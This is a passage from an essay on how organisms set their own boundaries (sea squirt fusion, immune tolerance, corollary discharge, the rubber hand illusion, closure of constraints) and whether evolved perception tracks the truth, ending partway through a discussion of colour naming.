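Many species have some conflict of this kind, so Okasha requires only that it be largely absent. That leaves open how much conflict is too much. The amount of selfish DNA would be a poor measure, because nearly half of the human genome comes from elements that once copied themselves from place to place, and most of them no longer do. A better measure is how many of an organism's traits work against its reproduction. By that measure, humans easily meet Okasha's requirement, and so does the fly, except in how it makes sperm.

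## How organisms mark and maintain their own boundaries

Many organisms distinguish themselves from their surroundings without help from an observer. A body can reject a graft, and an animal can ignore a sound because it made the sound itself. If an organism sets its own boundary, a biologist can discover that boundary by watching what the organism does. This would be a good case of intrinsic preference, provided the organism's various ways of drawing the boundary agree.

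### Fusion and rejection in sea squirts

The golden star tunicate, *Botryllus schlosseri*, is a sea squirt that grows in flat colonies. According to *The Fetal Allograft Revisited*, a colony can contain up to a thousand genetically identical animals, each 1 to 1.5 millimetres long. They live in a common jelly and share blood vessels, which end in small sacs. When two colonies grow into each other, their sacs either join, letting blood flow between the colonies, or become inflamed and leaky, leaving a dark scar.

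De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena (2025), in *Histocompatibility in Botryllus schlosseri and the origins of adaptive immunity*, explain that a single region of the genome controls whether two colonies fuse. Each colony carries two copies of the region, and two colonies fuse if they share at least one version. Most populations contain more than 300 versions. If 300 were equally common, unrelated colonies would fuse only about 1.3% of the time, but full siblings whose parents had four different versions would fuse 75% of the time. Colonies that fuse are therefore usually close relatives.

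This matching rule doesn't sort colonies into separate individuals. A colony with versions *a* and *b* can fuse with an *a*/*d* colony on one side and a *b*/*e* colony on the other. The two outer colonies have no version in common and would reject each other if they touched, yet the middle colony now connects their blood vessels. The outer two belong to one individual if we go by circulation, but not if we go by genetic matching.

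After two colonies fuse, the stem cells that produce eggs and sperm can move from one to the other, so a body with one genotype may pass on the genes of another. *From seabed to sickbed* adds that the fused colony can resorb one partner's body entirely. De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena think the danger of losing the germ line in this way maintains such a precise recognition system. If they are right, selection favours marking the body's boundary for much the same reason that it favours policing inside the body.

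### What the immune system accepts

Immune cells consume the body's own dead cells and help to repair its tissues, and they actively tolerate large communities of foreign microbes. *Immunology and individuality* (Pradeu, 2019) reviews this evidence, which counts against both parts of an idea that most immunologists adopted from the virologist Macfarlane Burnet. Burnet suggested that an immune system rejects everything foreign to the organism and leaves alone everything that originates in it, which would make the organism's boundary easy to find.

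Pradeu and several immunologists propose instead a "discontinuity theory", in which the immune system attacks when the molecules its receptors detect in a particular tissue change quickly. It tolerates molecules that persist or appear slowly, wherever they came from. Both theories predict that a body will attack most grafts and sudden infections, but only the discontinuity theory predicts that it will tolerate chronic viruses and the bacteria that settled in it early in life. The theory also predicts that a fast-growing tumour will provoke an attack and a slow-growing one won't, although both consist of the body's own cells.

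*Dynamical model and geometric insights in the discontinuity theory of immunity* models immune cells, including the regulatory cells that restrain the others, with equations that reproduce this sensitivity to speed. In some conditions, a slow-growing challenge in the model also weakens the response to a fast-growing one. The model makes the theory more plausible by showing that familiar kinds of cells could behave as the theory requires, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

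The discontinuity theory explains what a body tolerates better than what belongs to it. It accounts for tolerance of gut bacteria and of a chronic virus in the same way, but few people would call the virus part of the patient. Pradeu himself holds that biological individuality comes in degrees and depends on the question being asked. The immune system may separate what it tolerates from what it attacks, but an observer still has to decide which tolerated things count as part of the organism.

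### Sensations an animal causes itself

Nervous systems draw a boundary between sensations that an animal causes and those that the rest of the world causes. When motor areas send a command to the muscles, they also send sensory areas a signal about the expected results, called a corollary discharge.

Male field crickets sing by rubbing their forewings together. The song exceeds 100 decibels at its source, and a cricket's ears are on its front legs. *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes how James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig discovered why singing doesn't deafen the cricket to other sounds. Its auditory neurons fired less during its own song than when it rested and heard 100-decibel pulses of sound. When Poulet and Hedwig removed one forewing, so that the cricket moved the other in silence, inhibitory signals still reached the auditory neurons in time with the wing.

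Next, Poulet and Hedwig cut all the relevant nerves except the auditory ones, so that the cricket produced commands to sing but neither moved its wings nor felt them. The inhibitory signals continued in time with the commands, so they could not have come from the ears or wings. The researchers traced the signals to a neuron that plays no part in producing the song. Activating this neuron suppressed the auditory neurons, and inactivating it removed the inhibition during singing.

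Crickets also have wind sensors at the rear that help them escape predators. Singing males aren't startled by the air currents from their own wings, but they still react to other wind. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, blew air at crickets whose nervous systems were producing the commands to sing while their wings stayed still. Neurons in the escape pathway fired less when the air coincided with singing activity, even though it came from the experimenters. The cricket's nervous system therefore identifies self-caused wind by its timing. This rule should rarely fail in nature, because few other winds match the rhythm of a cricket's wings.

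In people, the signal seems to carry more detail. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) reports that the auditory cortex responds less when people say a syllable than when they hear a recording of themselves saying it. This reduction shrinks or disappears if experimenters distort the voice as the person speaks, so the brain must be predicting how the voice will sound. In more than a dozen studies, the reduction was smaller in people who had schizophrenia or were at high risk of it than in healthy people. Whitford and Ford think this may help to explain why some patients believe someone else caused sensations that they caused themselves.

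The boundary between self-caused and external sensations differs from the boundary of the body. A cricket's nervous system treats the cricket's own song as self-caused, even though the sound reaches its ears through the air. When someone else lifts your arm, you feel your own body move, but the movement has an external cause.

### Feeling that a rubber hand is one's own

The feeling that an arm is yours depends on several senses, and experimenters can change it within seconds. In the rubber hand illusion, a screen hides a participant's real hand while a rubber hand lies in view. If an experimenter touches both hands at the same time and in the same places, many participants start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs.

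Coppi, Jensen and Ehrsson (2025), in *Feeling pain from a rubber hand*, compared matching taps on a rubber hand and a participant's hidden hand with taps that were a second apart and on different parts of the two hands. Thirty participants rated the statement "I felt as if the rubber hand were my hand" from −3 to +3. The average was 1.0 after matching taps and −1.1 after mismatched ones. A second group pointed to where they felt their hidden finger was, and their answers shifted about 12 millimetres further towards the rubber hand after matching taps than after mismatched ones. A third group pointed to where they felt a painful laser pulse on the hidden hand, and the difference was about 15 millimetres.

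The rubber hand illusion may be partly due to suggestion. Lush and colleagues, in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, found that people who respond strongly to hypnotic suggestion also report a stronger illusion. Suggestibility accounted for about 9% of the variation in reports among 353 students. Slater and Ehrsson (2022), in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, reanalysed the same data and found that matching touch produced a stronger illusion at every level of suggestibility. In their models, the timing of the touch mattered two to three times as much as suggestibility, and expectations hardly mattered. Lush and Seth (2022), replying to an earlier criticism, had claimed only that the reports are at least partly a response to cues about what the experimenters expect, which is compatible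 with the reanalysis.

These boundaries can differ within one person. The immune system may attack a transplanted kidney that is keeping the person alive, while the person feels neither the kidney nor the attack. The immune system tolerates gut bacteria, but they don't feel like part of the body. A rubber hand can feel like part of the body even though it has no nerves or blood supply. An observer who wants to use the organism's own boundary must therefore choose which mechanism to rely on. But most body parts, such as a rabbit's leg, fall inside all of these boundaries.

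### Systems that maintain their own constraints

Some theorists look for a more basic boundary in the way an organism produces itself, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called autopoiesis. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) summarises the idea as an organisation that produces itself through its own activity and makes its own boundary from within. For example, a cell's enzymes make the fats in its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. A bottle also keeps its contents together, but the contents don't make the glass. Autopoiesis is therefore a much stricter requirement than having a Markov blanket.

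Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, define a constraint as something that acts on a process but stays the same during that process. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction without being used up. Over a longer time the enzyme breaks down, and other processes have to replace it. A system has closure of constraints if its constraints depend on one another and help to maintain one another.

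*Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) gives the example of three constraints, A, B and C, that direct the energy released by three processes. The work those processes do rebuilds A, B and C. The cylinders of a car engine also direct energy, by turning the expansion of hot gas into motion, but the motion doesn't build new cylinders.

A candle is harder to classify. Its flame melts wax, the wax rises up the wick and vaporises, and the burning vapour keeps the flame hot. Each process helps produce another, but nothing in the cycle replaces the wick. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) classifies candles and tornadoes as systems whose processes form a closed cycle but whose constraints do not necessarily form one.

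Montévil and Mossio suggest using closure to mark the boundaries between interacting organisms. One way to do this is to list all the constraints and draw an arrow from each one to every other constraint it helps maintain. Two constraints belong to the same system if there is a path along the arrows from the first to the second and another path back. A given set of arrows always produces exactly one division, and nobody has to choose a threshold.

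The hard part is deciding which arrows to draw. Bees feed on flowers and pollinate them. Over several years each helps maintain the other, so the procedure returns one system containing both. Over an afternoon, a flower doesn't need bees to stay intact, so the procedure returns them as separate systems. The boundary therefore depends on the timescale, as it did for the bits that swapped values.

In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) accept that symbioses and ecosystems might have closure, but think closure is very unlikely outside biology. Critics such as the philosopher Justin Garson consider the theory too liberal. Rider, in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, replies that these critics misunderstand the purpose of a general model, which deliberately leaves out details. This is a reasonable defence of closure as an account of what living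 systems have in common, but it doesn't establish where the boundary of a particular organism, such as a bee, lies.

### Information that keeps a system going

A different approach is to ask what information about its surroundings a system needs to persist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, scramble the correlations between a system and its environment and measure how much this reduces the system's ability to persist. A rock lasts about as long if we move it to a different field, and a hurricane is little affected over the next hour if we move it to a different stretch of warm ocean. But a bird that has hidden its winter food is more likely to die if we move it to a random forest, because its memories no longer match its surroundings.

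Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure a system's viability after a time τ by how concentrated its probabilities are:

V = −H(X_τ)

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Suppose a bird's food is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the bird starves if it remembers the wrong one. A living bird is in one of two states, depending on what it remembers, and a dead bird decays into one of 16 equally likely states. If every bird remembers correctly, all survive and the entropy at the end of winter is 1 bit. If we scramble the memories, half the birds die and the entropy is 3.5 bits. The loss of viability, ΔV, is therefore 2.5 bits.

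The semantic information is the smallest amount of correlation that preserves the original viability. In this example it is 1 bit, because the bird needs to remember which of two places is right. If the bird's feathers matched the bark of the nearest tree but this didn't benefit the bird, the match would add correlation but no semantic information. ΔV can also be negative, for example in a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

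All of this assumes a division into system and environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest comparing divisions by such measures and choosing the one with the highest score, which might detect agents automatically. They left both the search and the choice of measure to future work.

In the example, including the hidden food in the system reduces ΔV to zero, because the bird's memory no longer corresponds to anything outside the system. That helps to keep the boundary near the bird. But ten unrelated birds, treated as one system, have a ΔV of 25 bits, so a search using this rule would rank an arbitrary collection of birds above a single bird. The measures of Krakauer and colleagues had the same problem with size. Dividing semantic information by total correlation removes the advantage, but then one bird and ten birds have equal scores.

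Entropy is also a doubtful measure of survival, since a stuffed bird stays in a predictable state for longer than a living one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow for other measures. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, define survival as staying within certain limits, such as a minimum energy reserve. They then classify every possible state of the organism and its environment by whether it leads to survival or death, and by the cause of death.

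Suppose the level of a nutrient in a cell swings above and below normal, and each swing is 73% as large as the one before. The cell dies if the level falls more than 1 unit below normal. If the level starts at a peak 1.3 units above normal, it will fall to 0.95 below and eventually settle. If it starts at a peak of 1.5, the cell will die, even though the level would otherwise have settled too. The line between survival and death passes through a peak of about 1.37, from which the level falls just to the limit and then rises again. McShaffrey and Beer find such lines by starting from the points where a path only touches a limit and running the equations backwards in time.

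Their method also covers several organisms at once. It can show, for instance, whether a cell will survive the death of the neighbour it interacts with. But McShaffrey and Beer specify the organisms and their limits in advance, so the equations determine which states are fatal but not which parts of the world are organisms.

### Levin's larger selves

The biologist Michael Levin thinks the boundary of a self can grow and shrink. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he defined a self by the scale in space and time of the goals it can pursue. A single cell controls conditions inside and near itself, but the cells that regrow a salamander's leg seem to work towards a shape far larger than any of them. Levin attributes this partly to gap junctions, channels that let charged particles and small molecules pass directly between neighbouring cells. A signal that arrives this way doesn't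 show which cell it came from, so he argues that connected cells come to share memories and goals. He interprets cancer as a cell disconnecting from the others and returning to smaller goals of its own.

One of the main experiments uses planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy* (2017), Durant, Levin and colleagues cut off the worms' heads and tails and kept the middle pieces for three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions. They then moved the pieces to plain water. About a quarter grew a head at each end, while most of the others became normal-looking worms. Weeks later, they cut the normal-looking worms again, this time without octanol, and about a quarter of the new pieces also grew two heads.

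The normal-looking worms must therefore have retained some effect of the octanol that did not show in their anatomy. Nobody had changed their genes, but the pattern of voltage across their bodies was abnormal. This is good evidence that connected cells hold information about the body's layout that outlasts the treatment, but weaker evidence that gap junctions alone are responsible, because octanol also affects cells in other ways.

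It is also unclear whether the cells have pooled their goals. A network of cells with two stable patterns of voltage could store whether the worm grows one head or two without having either as a goal. Levin describes the result as a change to the goal of the whole worm. One could equally say that blocking the junctions split a larger self in two, and each half grew its own head. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted which of these would happen before the worms regrew.

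### Whether agency explains anything more

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne reject the broader idea that evolutionary biologists need to study the agency of organisms, which they define as a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that all organisms have, even those without a nervous system. Supporters of the idea have claimed that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain this agency. DiFrisco and Gawne find that claim theoretically unsound and see no evidence that it could advance experimental research. In their view, complex feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same behaviour better. For a planarian, that would mean identifying the signals that cells use to detect what is missing and explaining why worms that responded to those signals left more offspring.

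Defenders of explanation by goals, such as the philosopher Denis Walsh, think that a list of mechanisms misses a pattern. A planarian that loses its head and one that loses its tail go through different changes, but both end up as complete worms. If we know the goal, we can predict the outcome of a new kind of cut and explain why one set of changes occurred rather than another. Supporters of closure add that a self-maintaining system has a goal because of its present organisation, whatever its evolutionary history. Mossio and Bich argue that the system's activity contributes to the conditions of its own existence.

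Neither reply shows that mechanisms and selection leave something unexplained. A thermostat also reaches the same temperature from different starting points, and its wiring explains why. But the replies give biologists a reason to talk about goals, especially when they know what a system achieves but not yet how. Levin similarly defends his approach by pointing to the experiments it suggests. The planarian experiment doesn't settle whether this defence works, because someone who knew only that gap junctions carry signals between cells would also have had good reason to block them and see what grew.

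## How evolved perception picks out objects and agents

An animal also has to divide up the world outside its own body, for example by seeing a rabbit instead of patches of brown and green. Psychologists have studied what perceivers treat as units, often by testing infants or newly hatched animals, which have had little time to learn. Their results raise the question of whether natural selection favours divisions that match the world or only divisions that help an animal survive and reproduce.

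### Objects in infancy

When a cat sits behind a fence post, the eye receives two patches of fur with a post between them, but adults see one cat. To find out whether infants also join up such patches, Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed four-month-olds a rod behind a block that hid its middle. They repeated the display until each infant looked for half as long as at first. Then they removed the block and alternated two new displays, a complete rod and two short pieces with a gap between them. Infants usually look longer at whatever seems less familiar, so those who had perceived a single rod should look longer at the two pieces.

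Young infants who had watched a partly hidden rod move behind a block later looked longer at a broken rod than at a complete one, which suggests they had seen the hidden rod as a single object. After seeing a stationary rod, they looked at both displays equally. Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, reports that the direction of movement made no difference, and neither did an irregular shape or a mismatch between the colours and textures of the two visible ends. Adults also join up stationary surfaces if their colours match or their edges line up. Young infants can detect many of these matches but don't use them to find objects.

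A later experiment separated the movement of the rod from the movement of its image by seating infants in a chair that swung from side to side. When the rod stayed still, its image moved across their eyes, but they behaved like infants who had seen a stationary rod. When the rod moved with the chair, its image hardly shifted, yet they looked longer at the two pieces afterwards. Infants therefore seem to work out how surfaces move in space before they group them into objects.

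Touch gives similar results. Four-month-olds held a ring in each hand under a cloth that hid them. Infants whose rings moved rigidly together later looked longer at a picture of two separate rings, while those whose rings moved independently looked longer at a picture of connected rings. One process may handle both senses, although Spelke notes that two separate processes could give the same results.

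Spelke (1994) describes three principles that fit such findings. Cohesion means that a moving object stays connected and keeps its boundaries. Continuity means that it follows exactly one connected path through space and time. Contact means that objects move together if and only if they touch. Continuity lets an infant follow an individual object from place to place, whereas no fixed set of variables could track a glider in the Game of Life. In one test, an object disappeared behind one screen and an object later emerged from behind another, with nothing crossing the space between. Four-month-olds who saw this then looked longer at a display of one object than at a display of two, as if they had taken the earlier event to involve two.

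The principles also exclude some visible things, such as shadows. Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998) point out that shadows merge when they meet and break apart when they pass from one surface to another, which violates cohesion. A shadow also moves with the object that casts it without necessarily touching it. The things that satisfy the principles are roughly those a hand can pick up. In *Object Perception and Object-Directed Reaching in Infancy*, von Hofsten and Spelke (1985) found that five-month-olds reach for groups of surfaces as units, and not mainly for whichever surface is nearest, smallest or moving. By these principles, an infant watching the two masses on springs would pick out the masses, since their sum and difference have no surfaces.

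Spelke concedes that the principles cannot divide a scene completely. A horse and its rider touch and move together, so an infant who used only these principles would see one object. The principles do rule out a unit made of the rider's head and a tree behind it, so someone who knows what horses look like has fewer possibilities to consider. It is unclear how much of this ability infants inherit, because a four-month-old has already spent many hours watching things move.

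### Edges that line up

Infants learn some ways of finding objects. By seven months, but not at five, they use aligned edges and matching colours to join the visible parts of a partly hidden shape. Statistics from photographs of natural scenes help explain why this is worth learning. Geisler and Perry (2009), in *Contour Statistics in Natural Images*, measured the positions, directions and contrast of pairs of short edges taken from contours in such photographs. They worked out how an ideal observer would use these statistics to decide whether two edges on either side of a gap belong to the same contour.

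Suppose a certain alignment is nine times as common among pairs of edges from the same contour as among pairs from different contours. If half of all pairs share a contour, an observer who sees this alignment should be 90% sure that the two edges share one. If only one pair in ten does, the observer should be 50% sure. The best rule for grouping edges therefore depends on the scenes an animal lives among as well as on geometry.

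Geisler and Perry gave people the same task and found that the participants' performance closely followed the ideal observer's. This is good evidence that human vision suits natural scenes, but weaker evidence that we group edges correctly. Many studies of this kind first ask people to trace the contours in the photographs. Geisler (2006) calls it a "central assumption" that people can sometimes do this accurately enough to provide an approximate ground truth. If everyone made the same mistakes, the tracings would contain them too. We can check the grouping independently by pulling on a leaf and seeing which edges move with it.

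### Moving shapes and newly hatched chicks

People also pick out agents from very little information. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened, and all but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people. In a typical account, the large triangle bullied the others. The students knew they were watching shapes, but they used what Dennett later called the intentional stance, probably because a story about a chase is much shorter than a list of positions. Heider and Simmel had also designed the movements, so the goals that viewers saw were partly ones the researchers had put there.

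Newly hatched chicks are useful for testing whether such perception needs experience, because within hours of hatching they can walk towards what attracts them. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, chicks hatched in darkness, and the first things they saw were animations made only of moving points of light. They preferred to approach points that moved like those on a walking animal's body. According to *Naïve Chicks Prefer Hollow Objects*, chicks also prefer such movement to that of a rigidly rotating hen, and prefer a stuffed hen to a scrambled one.

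Self-propulsion is a particularly useful cue. *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion* explains that starting to move without a push distinguishes animals from most other things, whereas speed alone can mislead because a falling stone is also fast. In 2010 Elena Mascalzoni, Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara showed newly hatched chicks an animation in which one object started to move by itself and bumped into another, which then moved. The chicks later preferred to approach the object that had started by itself. Both objects had moved, so movement alone does not explain the preference.

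Chicks do not respond to every sign of life researchers have tested. Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues (2023), in *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*, found no preference for objects that kept their bodies facing one way, and *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* reports another negative result. Chicks therefore seem to respond to a short list of specific cues instead of having a general concept of an agent. Several of these cues also attract human infants and make adults see things as animate. Chickens and humans have evolved separately for roughly 300 million years, so either the cues are very old or they proved useful in both lineages. Either explanation would be better evidence for a convergent preference than agreement among humans is, though shared inheritance would be the weaker evidence of the two.

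### Why false alarms can pay

Selection can favour a perceiver that often detects agents that aren't there. Suppose an animal hears a rustle, and let *p* be the probability that a predator caused it. If failing to react to a predator costs *M* and reacting to the wind costs *F*, the animal should react when

p M > (1 − p) F, that is, when p > F / (F + M)

If a missed predator does 99 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the animal should react whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. Out of 1,000 rustles with a 2% chance of a predator, about 20 come from predators. Ignoring every rustle does 20 × 99 = 1,980 units of harm, while reacting to every rustle does 980, so reacting is much better even though 98% of the reactions are false alarms. If each false alarm also makes the animal miss a meal, so that *F* is 10, the threshold rises to about 9% and the animal should ignore these rustles.

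This calculation concerns what the animal should do, not what it should believe. An animal can run from a rustle while its brain correctly estimates a 2% chance of danger, just as a person can insure a house without expecting it to burn down. On this argument, we should therefore expect nervous behaviour, but false beliefs only if the animal cannot separate its estimate of the danger from its decision to run. The argument also applies to anything dangerous, including fires and falling branches, so it gives no special reason to expect a mechanism for detecting agents.

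The psychologist Justin Barrett proposed that humans have a hyperactive agency detection device, which he argued helps explain belief in gods and ghosts. If he is right, people who feel threatened should detect more agents that aren't there. David Maij, Hein van Schie and Michiel van Elk tested this in 2019 by frightening participants in several ways and then asking them to find a walking figure among moving dots or a voice in noise. Across their experiments, threat did not reliably increase false detections. A mild scare in a laboratory may be too weak to trigger the device, but an increase in false detections under threat should have been one of its clearest effects.

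The chicks' behaviour also fits poorly with a mechanism that evolved to detect predators. They preferred and approached animal-like movement, even when the movement was a cat's. This makes sense if the preference helps a chick find its mother, since the moving thing nearest to a newly hatched chick is usually a hen. The harm of missing a caregiver could also favour over-detection, but the chick should then approach what it detects instead of fleeing.

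Adults sometimes bring purposes into judgments about things that have none. *Mentalizing Objects* (Rose, 2021) describes experiments in which people read that a mechanism in a plant released too much toxin and killed the plant. They were much more likely to call the mechanism the cause if the story said it released the toxin intentionally. Rose thinks we treat almost any orderly event as a sign of agency, and that our understanding of minds and our understanding of physical things partly depend on each other. That would be hard to reconcile with our having a separate detector for agents. But the experiments tested how people respond to stories that mention intentions, which is quite different from perceiving an agent.

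Purpose also affects which things people count as single objects. In another of the stories, a man ties two pieces of rope together to drag an old water heater. Readers were more inclined to say that he had made a single object if the heater moved than if it stayed put. They judged a handshake to be a larger object only if it served as a sculptor's model. Rose concludes that philosophers should give common sense no weight in deciding when things compose a whole. The rope is a doubtful example, because the two pieces move together only when the heater moves, and by Spelke's principles moving together is itself a reason to see a single object. The handshake is better evidence, because the hands are the same in both versions.

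### Whether fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that selection doesn't favour true perception. He compares perception to the icons on a computer's desktop. Mark et al. (2010), which he co-wrote, explains that an icon's colour, shape and position don't resemble anything in the hardware or software, and that the icon is useful because it hides that complexity. On this view, the objects we perceive, such as a rabbit, might also be icons.

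Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, defend the idea with a theorem about an animal choosing between territories. The animal has a limited number of sensory states, and a fixed map determines which states of the world produce each one. It also has correct prior probabilities for the states of the world and a fitness function that gives each state's payoff. It can follow either of two strategies. With "Truth", the animal finds the most probable state of the world behind each sensation and chooses the sensation whose most probable state has the highest payoff. With "Fitness-only", it averages the payoff over all the states that could have produced each sensation, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

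In their example, an animal must choose between two foods, one of which smells sweet and the other sour. (The smells are added here to make the example easier to follow.)

| Food | How common | Chance of smelling sweet | Chance of smelling sour | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

A sweet smell most likely comes from B, and a sour one from C. Since B is worth more than C, the Truth strategy picks the sweet food, which is worth 5 on average. But the sour food has a one in five chance of coming from A, which raises its average worth to 6.6, so the Fitness-only strategy does better by picking it.

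The theorem states that, over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with probability at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where *n* is the number of sensory states. In a very large population, strict domination means Truth eventually dies out. The bound is uninformative for two or three sensory states, where it is −1 or 0, but it reaches 0.5 for five and 0.9 for 21.

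Fitness-only can never do worse on a single free choice, because by definition it maximises the expected payoff. Prakash and colleagues estimate how often it does better by counting the ways the two strategies could choose the same territory, assuming no particular relation between payoffs and probabilities. They allow payoffs to jump arbitrarily between similar states of the world. If each sensation instead covers a narrow range of quantities with similar payoffs, the most probable quantity has about the same payoff as the average one, and the two strategies will nearly always choose the same territory. Real payoffs often change gradually, so the bound may greatly overstate how often the strategies differ.

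The names of the strategies are misleading too. Fitness-only uses the probability of every possible state of the world, while Truth discards every state but the most probable. Someone who wanted to know the truth would have no reason to throw those probabilities away. So the example is a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but not against representing the world accurately.

### Grouping by quantity or by payoff

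Both strategies in the theorem use the same sensory categories, so the theorem doesn't show which categories selection would favour, but a smaller case does. Suppose a resource comes in equally common quantities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are worth 1, 5, 5 and 1 to an animal because too little and too much are both bad. An animal with only two categories picks the better of two random options.

If the animal groups by quantity, putting 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, each category has an average payoff of 3, so choosing between them doesn't help and the animal gets 3 on average. If it groups by payoff, putting 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, it gets 5 unless both options are poor, in which case it gets 1. Both are poor a quarter of the time, so its average is ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 1 = 4.

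Both groupings provide 1 bit of information about quantity, so the advantage doesn't come from knowing less. Separating quantity 1 from the other three provides only 0.81 bits but earns 3.5, still more than grouping by quantity. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) examine all 15 groupings of four equally likely states in the preprint *When Does Less Information Pay?* and find similar cases. One grouping with 1 bit of information allows perfect performance on a task, while another with 1.5 bits allows only 75% accuracy. They also show that adding distinctions to a grouping can never lower the best possible score if the distinctions use no resources. In the quantity example, an animal that perceives all four quantities also earns 4. Payoff categories therefore do better only when the number of categories is limited or each one uses resources.

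It is also debatable whether grouping by payoff is untrue. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen has objected that Hoffman's animals perceive payoffs accurately. Hoffman's response, in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), refers readers to a reply from 2015. Cohen's point seems right for this example, since quantities 2 and 3 really do have a payoff of 5. But an animal with other needs would have different payoffs and would group the quantities differently. Only animals with the same needs would converge on the payoff categories, whereas animals with different needs could share categories based on quantity.

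### Many goals and changing goals

If the same quantities have payoffs of 1, 1, 5 and 5 in another season, grouping by quantity yields 4 and the old payoff grouping yields 3. Over a year with equal seasons, an animal limited to either grouping averages 3.5, while one that perceives all four quantities gets 4 throughout. The second goal therefore makes it useful to distinguish all four quantities.

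Berke and colleagues (2022) made this point against Hoffman. They simulated organisms that used one fixed perceptual system for several tasks, and the fittest organisms were those that perceived the world accurately. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, provides a mathematical account. If an animal has to estimate the value of each state for various tasks, its average loss from putting states into the same category is

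Σ [π(w₁) π(w₂) / π(C)] σ²(w₁, w₂), summed over every pair that shares a category

where π is the probability of a state or category, C is the category that contains the pair, and σ² is the average squared difference between the values of the two states across the tasks. For the two seasons, both of the original groupings have a loss of 2, while putting 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 has a loss of 4. The loss is zero only if the animal separates every pair of states that its tasks distinguish. With a single task this leads to Hoffman's payoff categories, and as an animal's tasks become more varied, the best categories become finer or stay the same.

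Dalla Riva calls the result "ecological veridicality", because it preserves the distinctions that matter to the animal and may lose others. The condition doesn't require the categories to have any order, so an animal could perceive the four quantities as four unrelated colours and still satisfy it. Dalla Riva cites an argument by Anderson (2015) that partly explains why perception would be ordered. An animal that groups 1 with 4 can tell that something is wrong but not whether it needs more or less. To correct the problem, it needs a perception that rises or falls with the quantity.

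Other replies depend on how animals combine or use information. Manolo Martínez (2019) argued that some signals are useful only in combination. If a berry is worth eating when it is red in summer or green in winter, colour alone has no payoff, so an eye that detects colour will be more useful than one built to detect payoff. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, model a changing environment and find that seemingly useless information increases fitness up to a point, even when the organisms being compared use the same number of bits.

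*The Requirement for Cognition, in an Equation* (2024) makes a related argument about movement. The expected payoff of an action is the sum, over all states, of each state's probability multiplied by the action's payoff in that state. An animal with only one kind of choice needs to get very few of these sums right, while one that leaps, turns and grabs needs to get many different ones right. Enough different sums will determine all the probabilities. This is a plausible reason to expect that animals have an accurate sense of space, at least if they move quickly among obstacles.

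These replies are strongest if perception stays the same when goals change, but some evidence suggests that it doesn't entirely. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) discusses an earlier task in which people glimpsed an array of coloured circles and named the most common colour, which they could do while ignoring the rest. In three new experiments, success depended increasingly on knowing how common all the colours were. A model that kept only a summary best fitted people's choices in the easiest version, while a model that kept the whole distribution did so in the most demanding one. People may have changed what they took in or only what they used to decide. If they changed what they took in, a perceiver can partly adjust its categories to the task, and the case for accurate perception is weaker than Berke and colleagues suggest.

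### Whether the theorem undermines itself

Hoffman also applies the theorem to space, time and shape, and concludes that they are the wrong terms for describing objective reality. Critics object that he relies on evolutionary theory, which is about organisms that compete for resources in space and reproduce over time. If none of these are real, we lose our reason to believe that evolution shaped our perception. The objection resembles Bagwell's point that eliminativists need organisms to explain why we believe in organisms.

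Prakash and colleagues assume "universal Darwinism", the idea that natural selection can occur wherever something meets Lewontin's three conditions. On this view, natural selection could operate in a reality without space or physical objects. But our evidence that it operated on our ancestors comes from fossils, anatomy and genes, which are objects in space and time.

A better defence is that the argument is conditional. The abstract of the published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), starts by assuming that perception involves inference about an objective world, then argues that selection would favour a strategy that does not try to estimate that world. One can assume something in order to refute it without contradicting oneself. But such a refutation shows only that at least one assumption is false. A critic can reject the assumption that payoffs vary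 arbitrarily, or that an animal has one goal at a time, and still accept that there is an objective world.

### Naming colours

Colour words are a good test of convergent preference, because the light that surfaces reflect varies continuously and has few obvious boundaries. Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Naftali Tishby (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, asked whether languages divide colours in a way that balances simplicity against accuracy. They used a method called the information bottleneck, which looks for the words that minimise

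I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

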